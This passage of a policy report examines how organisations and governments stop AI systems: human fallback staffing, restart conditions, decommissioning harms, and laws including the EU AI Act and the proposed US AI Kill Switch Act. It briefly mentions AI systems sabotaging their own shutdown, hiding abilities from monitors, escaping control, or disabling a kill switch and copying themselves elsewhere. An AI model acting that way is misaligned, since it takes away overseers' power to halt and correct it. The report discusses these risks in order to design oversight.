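a year on top of that. The total is $1.3 million, so the fallback is worth having, mainly because of stops the hospital would not choose. A marketing team that could wait a month for its model probably doesn't need one. Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without AI, such as enough staff to triage patients or authorise payments.

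### Keeping people in practice

The hospital's fallback depends on people who can still sort referrals. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) points out that organisations often expect human skill to return by itself once they remove an AI system. Earlier research on automation found that people who no longer do a job routinely are badly prepared to take it over in an emergency.

If the hospital receives 300 urgent referrals a day and one person can sort 20, it needs 15 people who are in practice. If each spends one working day in ten sorting referrals by hand, the practice takes up the equivalent of

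15 × 0.1 = 1.5 full-time jobs

Some of that spending has a second benefit, because staff can compare their decisions with the model's and may notice a fault sooner. One day in ten may not be enough for some jobs, and a drill would show whether it is.

### Conditions for switching it back on

None of the laws Perez examined specifies who may allow a halted AI system back into use, or on what evidence. An organisation can set these rules itself. The hospital might require the supplier to explain the missed cases, test the repaired model on past referrals the supplier has not seen, and run it alongside human staff for two weeks. Someone other than the supplier should decide whether it has passed.

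Perez recommends that government orders to stop a system expire after a short time unless officials show again that the stop is necessary. Each order should also name the conditions for returning the system to service and the person who will certify that the company has met them. But if an agency missed the deadline, a dangerous system could return to service. The grounding of the 737 MAX avoided this risk because it was open-ended.

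The developer should keep the withdrawn model because investigators may need it to reproduce the fault. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve a model's weights and operating records when they receive a shutdown order.

### Clearing up afterwards

Switching a system off does not undo its effects. Frimpong calls what remains "AI debris" and describes six kinds: damaged trust, unsettled responsibility, lost skills, faulty data, routines built around the system, and lasting harm to people it treated unfairly.

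The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare-benefit claims as possible fraud. The program treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. That year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

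Most of this harm happened while the program was in use, so it is a poor measure of what a withdrawal leaves behind. But it shows that repairing the damage can take years longer than switching off the system. Frimpong's other case, a hiring tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017 and later abandoned, is weaker. The tool learned to mark down women's applications. Frimpong suggests that it may have gone on influencing recruiters, but acknowledges that nobody has published evidence of this.

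Under Frimpong's proposed checklist for decommissioning, the organisation preserves a record of the decisions the system influenced, investigates what went wrong, repairs the harm, lets people challenge past decisions, and names someone who stays responsible after the shutdown. At the hospital, staff would recheck patients the model had ranked as less urgent. They would also keep its rankings out of the data used to train a replacement, which might otherwise learn the same mistakes. This is much easier if the hospital has marked which entries in its records came from the model.

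Frimpong expects organisations to adopt such a checklist mainly where regulators or customers insist on it. A company that has just withdrawn a failed product has little reason of its own to look for more people the product harmed.

### What the law provided in late 2026

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping. This proportion understates how common such requirements are in law, because the 40 include 13 American state laws on companion chatbots, which all address much the same problem, and 12 international agreements, technical standards and company policies, most of them voluntary. If the chatbot laws count as one and those 12 are left out, the proportion is seven of 16. However, only three of the seven, those of the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping an AI system while it is running.

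| Law | Who can stop what | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A human overseer can interrupt the system, and the organisation using it must suspend its use | For suspension, reason to think that normal use presents a risk |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission can make the provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The Commission judges it necessary |
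| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can require suspension | A serious incident |
| US AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | The Secretary of Homeland Security can order a shutdown | A "covered incident" has occurred |

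The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to have a stop button or a similar way to halt them "in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state, and no public authority can press the button. An organisation using such a system must suspend it if the organisation sees a risk, but it relies on the provider for most of what it knows about the system. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission's power over general-purpose models already applies, and a provider that disobeys can be fined 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

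In South Korea, a developer, provider or user who receives a shutdown request must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because the law spreads the power to request a shutdown across the central government and gives no agency the job of preparing to use it. The minister responsible can recommend that companies build in an emergency shutdown but cannot require it. A newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

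The United States had no law written for stopping a running AI system, so the government used export controls against Fable 5. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, complained that Washington had to "improvise with a blunt trade instrument" because it had no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and a Texas Republican, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off particular users and shut the model down. They would also have to report, within 15 days, any incident in which an AI system sabotages its own shutdown, hides its abilities or actions from a monitor, escapes control, or unintentionally causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

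After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

The bill might not have covered either of the summer's two main incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) notes that the bill excludes structured testing and applies to systems offered to outside users. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

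The bill would also be hard to apply to Fable 5. A jailbreak that has hurt nobody is not clearly a covered incident. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, and Fable 5 was three days old. Officials might count the income from Anthropic's earlier models, and the secretary could change the definitions by rule. But a threshold based on the previous year's revenue could exempt a new model when stopping it would be cheapest.

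The bill was still in committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends, and the Democrats will control both chambers in the next one, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). Trump said before the election that he would veto Democratic bills, though this one has support in both parties. Competing bills include the AI Emergency Button Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency write standards for controlling AI agents, according to *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026). In September, Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce another kill-switch bill, but *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote.

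### Attacks, abuse and false alarms

A shutdown system gives attackers a new target. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. They found it only because it had accidentally stopped the plant. An attacker might also send a false order to stop. Perez therefore recommends that a separate system, which the AI agent cannot change, check who sent each order and whether that person had the authority to give it.

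Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the opposite problem, that a capable model may disable the switch or copy itself elsewhere. Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly reauthorizes them, so a model could not keep one running just by blocking a stop command. But if the reauthorization service failed, every hospital relying on those chips could lose its AI at the same time.

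Governments can also misuse the power to stop AI, as a federal judge found the Trump administration had done with Claude. Requiring written reasons, a time limit and quick access to a court makes such misuse harder. It also makes officials prepare a better case than the government had for its 2010 drilling moratorium.

Even honest officials and managers will order more unnecessary stops if stopping is easy. The hospital with a fallback should stop its model at a 25 percent probability of a fault, so on average three of every four such stops will be false alarms. Stopping is still worthwhile because four stops cost $12 million and prevent $20 million of harm. But staff may lose patience after the third false alarm and ignore the next warning, so managers should explain the odds beforehand and review whether their estimates were right.

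Making a stop harder to use has its own risks. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them.
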